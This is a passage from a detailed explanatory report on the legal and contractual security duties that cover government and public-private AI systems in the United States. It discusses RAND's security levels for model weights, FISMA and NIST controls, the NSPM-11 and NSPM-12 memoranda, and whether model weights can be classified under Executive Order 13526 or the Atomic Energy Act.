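# Security obligations for AI built by governments or through public-private partnerships

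## What kinds of AI do governments build, and what needs protecting?

Governments have used software that learns from data for decades to forecast the weather, sort mail and read satellite photographs. In the 2020s many also adopted large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some public bodies train models themselves, but they usually need a company for a frontier model, one at least as capable as any other of its time. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that the Department of Defense drove much of the early work on the internet and microprocessors, while private firms have driven frontier AI.

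Ownership is often mixed. A model may belong to one company and run on a government supercomputer that a second company operates. Each party may have some duty to protect the system, and those duties depend on the arrangement.

### Six arrangements

Who is responsible for protecting what depends mostly on who owns the model's weights, who runs the computers that hold them, and who employs the people with access. The weights are the learned numbers that encode what a model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a particular contract can change any of them.

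| Arrangement | Owner of the weights | Who runs the computers | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency builds in-house | The government | The agency, or a cloud company that it pays | The agency |
| A contractor runs a government-owned laboratory | The government or the contractor, as the operating contract provides | The contractor, on government property | The contractor |
| A public body and a company do joint research | The company keeps what it brought; the agreement divides the rest | Either or both | Each side employs its own |
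| An agency commissions or buys a model | Usually the supplier | The supplier, a cloud company or the agency | Mostly the supplier |
| A private model runs on government computers | The company | The government body or its contractor | Mostly the government body or its contractor |
| A private data centre stands on government land | The AI company | The data centre's operator and its tenant | Private companies |

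BlueBERT, a language model for medical text, is a small example of in-house work. Researchers at the National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of the US National Institutes of Health, made it in 2019 by further training BERT, a model Google had published, on abstracts of research papers and on hospital notes without patients' names. They published the weights, so anyone can download the model, but the hospital notes are still confidential. An agency can therefore have training data to protect even when its model is public.

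Contractor-run government laboratories are especially common in the United States. The Department of Energy owns seventeen national laboratories and pays companies, universities or non-profits to run all but one. Staff at those sixteen are not civil servants but employees of the management and operating contractor, the organisation that runs the site. Some of their AI work is among the most sensitive a government does. According to CSIS, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs, are developing AI for threat detection and for decision support in nuclear command and control.

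Joint research brings outside partners into government AI work. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on projects to improve AI safety and assess how well OpenAI's models reason. Such projects often use a cooperative research and development agreement, a US contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, facilities and results. The laboratory's scientists learn how the company's model behaves, and the company's engineers learn which problems matter to the laboratory. To encourage more of this work, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for laboratories and industry to build AI models together. The department's Genesis Mission is a larger programme of AI for science along the same lines.

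Buying an AI product is simpler because the agency gets the right to use it and the supplier keeps the weights. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for US government use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Agencies could run it in their own accounts on Microsoft's cloud. Ownership is less clear when the supplier trains the model further on the agency's own data. The new weights then draw on both the supplier's engineering and the agency's data, so both sides have a claim to them unless the contract settles who owns them.

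The best-known case of a private model on a government machine is also at Los Alamos. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, and scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI had set out the plan in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, with Microsoft as its deployment partner. The weights are a commercial product, but the people closest to this copy work for Triad National Security, the contractor that manages Los Alamos. OpenAI therefore relies on the laboratory to guard the copy, and the laboratory has to take OpenAI's word that nobody tampered with the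 model before it arrived.

At Portsmouth, Ohio, the government is mainly a landlord. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land at a former uranium enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a data centre campus planned to reach 10 gigawatts. OpenAI (2026) has contracted for about 8 gigawatts there, partly to train frontier models. OpenAI says SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. However, in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, the trade journalist Mitchell (2026) reported that OpenAI plans to build and operate the AI facility itself. Both accounts may be right if one refers to the building and the other to the computers inside it. Who operates the computers matters for security, because whoever services them can get physically close to the model weights.

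The campus also spans private and department-controlled land, so two neighbouring halls could fall under different terms. Its purpose may change too, since the department raised the possibility of dedicated support there for research that includes national security in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). These issues are not yet urgent because the first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a similar campus at Paducah, Kentucky, which should be complete in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

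### What an attacker could take or damage

Most writing on AI security starts with the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, makes the standard case for this. Training a frontier model takes huge quantities of data, scarce expertise and a great deal of computing power; estimates of the training cost were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids all of that. To run the model, he needs only modest computing power and a description of its architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights. He can also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

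Weights are also the easiest of these assets to defend. They take up a terabyte or more, so copying them is slow and conspicuous, and few people need to read them in full. An organisation can keep them on a few servers and monitor those closely.

Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model well, are harder to protect because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. The gains from such ideas are large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

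A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but they are only one model and become outdated. A stolen training method produces nothing by itself, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model he builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing it before publication would not have given a thief a usable model, but would have shown him how to make all his later models much more useful. Such insights are therefore most valuable to a large state or a rival developer, while a criminal gang could do little with them except sell them.

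Training data deserves more attention in government than it gets in the private sector. RAND left it out of its 2024 analysis, partly because companies often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from brokers. National laboratories, by contrast, hold decades of archived scientific records, and CSIS stresses that their supercomputers can generate data that exists nowhere else by simulating nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials. Models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, so the weights of a model trained on secret data may contain secrets too.

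Access to the running model also needs protecting, because someone with a working login can put the model to harmful use without having the weights. They may even get a rough copy by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training a cheaper model to imitate them, a method called distillation.

The rules repeatedly use four terms for attacks on these assets, and people often confuse them: theft, espionage, sabotage and misuse. Theft means copying something without permission. Espionage means secretly collecting information for a state or a rival. It may include theft, but a spy may learn more by reading the questions weapons scientists type into a model than from the model itself. Sabotage means damaging the assets, for example by planting corrupt examples in the training data, altering the weights, or cutting a data centre's power. Misuse means using the model for a harmful or forbidden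 purpose, and the person doing so may be authorised to use it. A rule against one of these may not prevent the others. For example, an agency could keep its weights perfectly secret and still run a model that someone sabotaged during training. Both RAND reports deal mainly with secrecy and leave out most of sabotage and misuse.

Mixing public and private work creates its own dangers. CSIS argues that when commercial AI work sits beside nuclear research, a hacker seeking only a company's trade secrets may also obtain information about weapons. The government might then mistake commercial spying for reconnaissance of its nuclear systems and respond far more harshly than it otherwise would. CSIS also expects attackers to target partners with weaker security instead of the well-defended laboratory. It points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which has used stolen access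 keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. CSIS cites no case of either danger at a national laboratory, but the concern about weak partners is better founded because attackers already work that way elsewhere.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling an AI system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploits of out-of-date software, bribery of staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

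| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; the ordinary protections of a commercial cloud |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guards at data centres; outside security reviews |
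| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on who may touch the weights; software that makes copying them hard; a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; staff with experience of state attackers; four independent layers of defence |
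| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels do not address insider threats until SL3. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks, sabotages or misuses a system, and RAND calls it one of the biggest remaining risks for an organisation at SL2. SL2 therefore leaves a serious gap for a laboratory with thousands of staff and many visiting partners.

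The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but it makes more effort at SL5. RAND defines SL4 around operations that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 around the few that it prioritizes above all others. RAND is also more cautious in describing SL5. It says a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

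RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale also covers only the protection of weights, so a project that meets SL4 may not protect its algorithmic insights equally well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for these insights, ISL1 to ISL5, and note that an organisation might sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

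Neither scale is binding. RAND published its levels in 2024 "for informational purposes only" and wrote that they are not a compliance regime. They have still been influential, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, takes its name from them. RAND also based the levels partly on rules that do bind some people. SL3 includes the measures of NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard that many defence contractors must follow, and SL5 calls for protection equal to that for top secret intelligence. A contractor may therefore already have to meet part of SL3, under a rule that wasn't written with AI models in mind.

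### Where a duty comes from

Whether anyone must meet a given security level depends on laws and agreements. A duty to protect an AI system can come from four sources, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind agencies and companies, and only the legislature can repeal it. For instance, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires every US federal agency to protect its information systems, whether or not they contain AI.

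An executive directive is an order from a president, or from an official with delegated authority, to the government's own departments. It takes effect quickly, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. It does not normally bind a private company unless it rests on a statutory power or an agency writes its terms into a contract.

Contracts are often the main source of duty for companies that work with government, and they bind only those who sign them. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA (2026) listed three executive orders whose aims the project serves. It also said that the selection was not a final award and that any agreement would depend on safety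 and security evaluations. The orders can already direct NNSA, but Amentum takes on a tenant's security duties only when it signs a lease that contains them.

Voluntary commitments are promises a company makes without a law or contract requiring them. Several AI developers have published policies that tie stronger security to more dangerous capabilities, and RAND designed its security levels partly to give such policies more substance. A company can usually rewrite its own policy at will, but a promise becomes enforceable once it is in a contract. An agency could already make SL3 binding on a supplier by writing it into the terms of purchase.

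The balance between law and contract varies across the six arrangements. An agency that trains a model with its own staff must mainly follow statutes and directives. Los Alamos is bound by those largely through Triad's contract. A company that trains its own model in a rented hall at Portsmouth must meet the legal requirements that apply to any developer, plus any security terms in the lease and its subleases.

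## What security rules bind an agency that builds or runs its own AI?

A federal agency that trains or runs an AI model must follow much the same security rules as it does for a payroll database. The main one is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which covers almost every information system the government uses. National security systems, which are federal systems for intelligence, military or classified work, must also meet stricter rules. In 2025 and 2026, Congress and the White House told officials to write AI-specific security policies, but little of that work is public.

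### The information security act

The Act makes the head of each agency responsible for its information security. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, the agency head must protect the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm that would result if someone read, used, disclosed, disrupted, altered or destroyed them without permission. This covers an AI model because its weights are information and the computers that hold them are an information system.

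The duty extends to systems that a contractor or other organisation operates on the agency's behalf. If a health agency pays a cloud company to train a model, the agency's head is still responsible for the security of the computers used. Under Circular A-130, the general policy on federal information from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agency heads remain accountable when outsiders host the government's information. The energy secretary is responsible for the security of Venado at Los Alamos, although a contractor's staff operate it.

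These duties fall on the agency, so it has to pass them to the contractor through the contract. The phrase "on behalf of" also limits what the Act covers, because a company that trains a model for its own customers and later sells the government access is not normally running its training computers on an agency's behalf. The Act therefore does little to protect a commercial model before it reaches a government system.

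Agency heads delegate most of the work to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior official whose main job is security. Together they must run an agency-wide security programme, train staff and contractors, and test the safeguards on every system in the inventory at least once a year. An inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, usually evaluates the programme each year. The agency must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it happened. OMB defines a major incident, so an agency that lost a model's weights would first have to judge whether the loss met that definition.

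### From impact rating to authority to operate

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST describes the work as a cycle, with six steps that follow general preparation such as deciding who is responsible for what. Suppose, for example, that a civilian health agency trains a language model on hospital records to find patients who might suit a clinical trial.

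The agency first categorises the system by how much harm a breach could do. FIPS 199, a binding NIST standard, requires it to rate the system low, moderate or high on confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system working). Leaked hospital records could do patients serious harm, so confidentiality is at least moderate. Tampering could steer patients into unsuitable trials, so integrity is moderate too, or high if the mistake might kill someone. Staff can search the records by hand if the model goes down, so availability is low. A civilian system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings, so this one is at least moderate.

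Next, the agency selects safeguards, which NIST calls controls, from SP 800-53, a catalogue of about a thousand. NIST provides a starting set, or baseline, for each of the three levels. The agency tailors the moderate baseline by adding controls where the system faces unusual risks and dropping any that do not apply. It can add special protection for the weights at this step.

The agency then implements the controls and records how it did so in a security plan. The moderate baseline includes least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their work requires. In draft advice on AI, NIST (2026) suggested giving each training pipeline its own account, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computers. An attacker who took over the account could then reach only part of the system.

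The controls are tested by assessors who did not build the system. For example, an assessor might try to open the weights from an account that should have no access to them. The agency lists the weaknesses the assessors find and sets dates for fixing them.

A senior official reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authority to operate, and the system can go live. The official may accept a known security gap because the agency needs the system, so the signature does not certify that the system is secure. Congress has pressed for quicker decisions. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 sets mandatory timelines for the Department of Defense to authorise cloud-hosted software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense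 Authorization Act* (2026).

Once the system is running, the agency monitors it and reassesses the risk after any significant change. This is harder for AI than for most software, because retraining can change what a model does while the servers and programs around it stay the same. NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It proposes that agencies' usual analysis of changes also cover the data pipeline and the model's behaviour.

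### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

NIST wrote SP 800-53 for all kinds of information systems and is preparing control overlays to adapt it to AI. An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments to a baseline for a particular type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. The title's wording follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

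The overlays are late. NIST originally hoped to publish a first draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. As of its last update, on 20 October, the project page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

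The volumes most useful for large language models also come towards the end of the series. After a general overview, NIST plans to cover predictive AI, then generative AI, then AI developers, and finally AI agents. The January outline covers predictive AI and gives two examples: software that forecasts when machinery will fail and software that screens job applicants. It assumes the system has a moderate impact rating and the agency has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST asked for comments on that assumption. A moderate level would suit the health agency's model but could be too low for a frontier model.

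The overlays will be voluntary even when they are finished. NIST describes them as a starting point that organisations "are not required" to use. OMB or an individual agency could make them compulsory for its own systems.

### The same model at a defence agency

Suppose a defence agency trains the same model architecture on surveillance reports to help a military command decide where to send its forces. The rules change when the agency determines what kind of system it has, before the first NIST step.

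The U.S. Code defines a national security system mainly by its purpose, in a provision alongside *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. The definition covers systems that involve intelligence, code-making and code-breaking for national security, or command of military forces, as well as systems that are integral to a weapon or critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. It also covers any system that must be protected at all times as classified, whatever its purpose. The planning model would qualify by its purpose alone, and probably by its secrecy too.

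A Department of Defense system can fall outside the definition of a national security system. A model that schedules appointments in military hospitals normally would, because Congress excluded routine administrative uses such as payroll and personnel management from the "critical to a mission" category. But if the civilian health agency trained a model on classified reports about foreign biological weapons, that model would run on a national security system.

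Some systems fall between the two. The U.S. Code gives the defense secretary authority over any of the department's systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission, even if they do not meet the main definition. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump counted those systems as national security systems too. The stricter rules could therefore apply to a logistics model that might look like routine administration, if troops could not deploy without it.

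The table shows what changes for the two models.

| | Health agency's trial model | Defence agency's planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | NIST, under OMB policy | The Committee on National Security Systems, with NIST standards as the usual minimum |
| How the impact ratings combine | The highest of the three applies to the whole system | The three ratings stay separate |
| Who can issue emergency directives | The homeland security secretary | The director of the National Security Agency |
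| Who hears of a serious incident | The federal incident centre, and Congress if it is major | The defence department's chief information officer or the National Security Agency, and Congress if it is major |
| What OMB gets from the yearly evaluation | The results | A summary and assessment |

The second row comes from an instruction that the Committee on National Security Systems issued before 2026. Under it, the planning model might be rated high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, and the agency would choose controls for each rating separately. NSPM-12 ordered a review of all the committee's existing instructions, so this one may change.

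The six steps are otherwise the same, and the defence agency also needs an authority to operate. The last row matters because the secrecy that protects these systems also reduces outside scrutiny. The U.S. Code limits what OMB receives about them, but OMB still oversees agencies' compliance with the Act.

### NSPM-12 and the national security system rules

NSPM-12, a presidential order signed on 12 June 2026, binds agencies that own or operate national security systems. It replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. If a later president revoked it, agencies would still have duties under the U.S. Code's *National security systems* section, which makes each agency head responsible for following the standards the president directs for these systems.

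The memorandum gives most of the power to the Committee on National Security Systems. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs it, and its members are senior technology officials from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA). The committee can issue directives and standards that every agency with a national security system must follow. It can also tell an individual agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a known or suspected threat.

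NIST standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, which means it could set a lower standard as well as a higher one. But the White House described the requirements as equal to or stricter than those for other federal systems, so a general weakening would go against the memorandum's stated purpose.

The director of the NSA keeps a separate power to issue emergency directives when a system faces a substantial threat, or when intelligence shows that an adversary can and intends to attack. The directive goes to the head of the agency and may require any lawful action in operating the system. With an AI model, that could mean disconnecting the servers that hold the weights. The power extends to systems that others operate for an agency, so the director could send the energy secretary an order about Venado. But the NSA loses some standing authority, because the committee now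 decides which of the NSA's longer-term binding directives to keep, and the NSA must then withdraw them as separate orders.

Agencies must also list their national security systems and update the list every year. The list need only include how many information systems the agency has and how many of them are national security systems. Nothing requires an agency to record which systems hold AI models or where copies of the weights are, so an agency could comply fully without knowing how many copies it has.

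The incident rules were still in development in December 2026. The NSA had until 11 August to recommend which incidents agencies must report. The committee then had 60 days to update its policies, and agencies had 60 days from the release of the standards to update theirs. If everyone used the full time, agencies would have until 9 December. The committee's review of its older policies runs to about the same date, so unfinished rules would not by themselves mean that anyone had missed a deadline.

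A commentary in the government technology trade publication Nextgov, *NSPM-12* (2026), praised the memorandum for naming responsible officials, setting hard deadlines and giving a committee real authority. It said NSPM-12 left agencies less room for delay than most such documents. But the memorandum is subject to available funding, and no measure under it may impede military or intelligence activities. Under a separate statute, the head of an intelligence agency may exempt a system from minimum security requirements, following procedures that the NSA sets. The NSA and the director of national intelligence must report those exemptions to Congress every year.

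### The AI policies that were due in 2026

NSPM-12 mentions AI only when citing the title of another memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed a week earlier. Much of NSPM-11 covers faster AI adoption and the terms that vendors must accept, but four of its provisions direct agencies to prepare their own security or governance rules.

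Section 3(c) calls for OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems that matches the rules for civilian AI as far as appropriate. Section 4(b) calls for a plan to give security agencies enough computing power, including AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". Section 5(e) is the most relevant to theft and sabotage because it requires baseline AI security practices for all national security agencies. Section 5(f) calls for standard ways to test AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems conform to their requirements.

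Congress had already given the Defense Department a similar task. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and the models in them. The text in the AI law database AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists threats the policy must address, including tampering with a model, leaking its data, and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model. The department must also review its current practices and report the gaps to Congress. A companion provision, section 1513, deals with procurement.

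| Document | Source | Due in 2026 | Who must receive or see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department policy on AI security | Section 1512 | 16 June | No requirement to publish |
| Report on the department's AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August | The two armed services committees |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | NSPM-11, 3(c) | 3 September | The agencies; no requirement to publish |
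| Plan for computing power and secure facilities | NSPM-11, 4(b) | 3 September | No requirement to publish |
| Baseline AI security practices | NSPM-11, 5(e) | 3 October | White House officials, before publication |
| Standard methods for testing AI | NSPM-11, 5(f) | 3 October | White House officials, then the public "where appropriate" |

All six dates have passed. As of early December 2026, no published version of the four NSPM-11 documents is known, and it is unconfirmed whether the Defense Department delivered its policy and report. This is only weak evidence that officials missed their deadlines, because most of the documents can lawfully stay inside government and the two due in October may still be with White House reviewers. The first NIST overlay is a clearer case of a missed date, because NIST intended it for public comment and NIST's page showed no draft almost four months after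 the target.

Any delay to the section 3(c) policy would matter more than usual, because NSPM-11 immediately cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. Until a replacement is in force, agencies have the general rules for national security systems and whatever AI policies they wrote for themselves. Outsiders cannot easily force the government to issue the policy, because NSPM-11 creates no right to enforce it in court.

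Nguyen and Horowitz (2026) assessed the memo separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, soon after the signing. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was right to build its own means of testing AI, because it depends on models it cannot make itself and a standard is worth little if nobody can check it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with the Biden memorandum than the White House admitted. He mainly doubted whether the administration would carry out what it had written. The missing documents do not show whether it will, and outsiders can check little without them.

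### Do the rules protect model weights?

These rules protect information systems in general, including those that hold AI weights. An agency that leaves its weights on an open server is failing in a legal duty, just as if it had left tax records there. The Act also covers unauthorised changes and disruption, so it deals with sabotage as well as theft. The rules' generality is therefore less of a weakness than it sounds, though they have also been criticised for setting no specific standard for weights.

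The second half is also right, at least for the public rules now in force. Neither the Act nor NSPM-12 contains anything comparable to the concrete measures for protecting weights in RAND's security levels. How well an agency protects its weights depends largely on the impact rating it gives the system. Under FIPS 199, that rating depends on the potential harm to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals. If a hostile state stole a frontier model, much of the damage might come years later and fall on other people. A cautious official could rate that harm as catastrophic, while another could rate it as moderate because the agency's own work would carry on as before.

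That choice can have large consequences. SP 800-53 includes a control called "Prevent Exfiltration", which is meant to stop data leaving a system without permission. The control is one of the most obvious defences against the theft of model weights, but the moderate baseline doesn't include it. NIST's January outline proposes adding it for predictive AI once a model is in use or under maintenance, but not during training. NIST reasons that a leak may do less harm during development, when ordinary IT safeguards may be able to prevent it. This makes sense for software that sorts job applications, but it would be a poor rule for a frontier model, because a copy saved near the end of training is worth almost as much as the finished one.

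The newer measures come closer to protecting the model itself. NSPM-11 defines AI security to include models as well as chips, data and software. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to address "model extraction", although security researchers normally use that term for reconstructing a model from its answers, not for copying the weights file. Section 6601 of the same act requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service, but guidance is not binding unless someone with authority adopts it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so a specific standard for weights could exist in secret.

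Agencies can act without waiting for any of this. When the health agency tailors its baseline, it can add "Prevent Exfiltration" and RAND's SL3 measures to the security plan, and the authorising official can withhold authorisation until these measures work.

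## Can an AI model be classified or export-controlled, and does it matter who built it?

The US government can classify a model's weights if it owns them, had them made or controls them. It generally cannot classify weights that a company made for itself with its own money, however dangerous the model is. Export controls can apply to an item regardless of who made it, but as of December 2026 the Commerce Department's control list has no entry specifically for model weights.

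### The ownership test

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, is the main binding rule on government secrets. Its text, on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions for classifying information:

1. An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
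3. The information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods, or technology related to national security.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage determines the classification level: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order covers recorded information in any physical form, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights.

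Weights that an agency builds itself meet the second condition but must still meet the others. The defence agency's planning model would probably qualify because it concerns military operations, and an enemy who had the weights could work out how a command is likely to act. The health agency's clinical trial model also belongs to the government, but an official would struggle to describe how a leak would damage national security. The order tells officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt.

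Whether jointly built weights can be classified depends on what each side contributed. Weights that a government laboratory's staff help train are at least partly produced by or for the government, so officials could classify them even if the company keeps the commercial rights. A model that the company finished before the project does not meet that condition just because the laboratory uses it.

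Companies can also come under the order partway through a project. A contractor or grantee that creates information it believes needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This could apply to a training method as well as to weights. However, the order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and a general improvement in how models learn might fall under that exception. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition.

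Privately built weights fail the test unless the government controls them. The difficult case is a private model on a government machine, such as OpenAI's o3 on Venado. Government contractors guard that copy on a classified network, so the government controls it in the everyday sense. But the order's implementing regulation defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, and no agency originated o3. It would also be strange to classify the file while OpenAI used an identical one to serve paying customers. The better reading is that the network and the scientists' questions are classified but the weights are not. An agency that wants classified weights can pay a company to make a special version, which would count as produced for the government.

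### Restricted Data and secrecy orders

Two statutes can impose secrecy on private work, and the Atomic Energy Act is the more powerful. Congress passed the first version in 1946 to continue the Manhattan Project's strict controls on nuclear information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Act protects Restricted Data, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified.

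The definition of Restricted Data does not require government ownership, so lawyers often describe such information as "born secret". But if someone in the United States generates nuclear information without a government contract, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data. According to the eCFR, they cannot delegate that decision.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model could communicate Restricted Data by giving instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it pieced them together from public sources. Officials who suspected this, it argues, could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. The paper relies on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that also drew on public sources. The government dropped the case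 after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the theory. The paper's claim that there is a high chance of liability seems too confident, because the Atomic Energy Act's most serious disclosure offences require intent to harm the United States or help another country, or at least reason to believe that this will happen.

The Act is even harder to apply to the weights. A model trained to design warheads could, as a whole, fit the definition of Restricted Data. But nuclear knowledge is a tiny part of what a general-purpose model's weights encode, and deciding that those weights were Restricted Data would make it unlawful to keep selling the model in its current form. Officials have so far preferred testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been checking since April 2024 whether Claude 3 Sonnet, a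 model from the AI company Anthropic, would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed on public sale.

The second statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies only to patent applications. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts for up to a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who wilfully breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

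A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act could cover a new way to train models, because a patent application has to explain how an invention works. It would rarely cover weights, which inventors have no reason to include in an application. A company can also avoid the Act by keeping its method a trade secret instead of patenting it. The Act therefore offers little protection for algorithmic insights and almost none for weights.

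### When a private model learns from classified data

A private model can process classified information without its weights changing. If an analyst gives it a classified report to summarise, the summary and any stored records of the exchange are also classified.

Further training changes the weights. Executive Order 13526 has a rule, called derivative classification, for "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. Whoever makes the new material must carry over the markings from the sources, and the material stays classified for as long as the longest-lasting source requires. A senior official does not need to make a new classification decision.

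The 2009 order does not say whether training counts as incorporation. An agency should assume that the new weights are as secret as the most secret document used to train them, because no test can prove that a model will never repeat its training data. One could still argue that training is not incorporation, since the weights are statistical and nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular secret.

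The company's original weights are unaffected because training produces a new version, but the company cannot take that new version back to its ordinary offices or use it to improve its public product. Even if the company owns the new weights under the contract, only people with the right clearance may handle them.

Engineers can limit how much of a model becomes classified. The order encourages people to put classified information in a separate addendum when it makes up a small part of a document. The nearest equivalent for a model is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train without changing the original ones. The agency could classify the adapter, and the combined model when it runs, while leaving the much larger original unclassified. The order does not mention adapters, so the agency should explain how to treat them in its classification guide.

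A model's weights can be classified even if its training data are not. Under the order, officials may classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something secret. For example, an agency might train a model on thousands of public shipping and purchasing records and find that it can predict where submarines will dock.

### What classification requires

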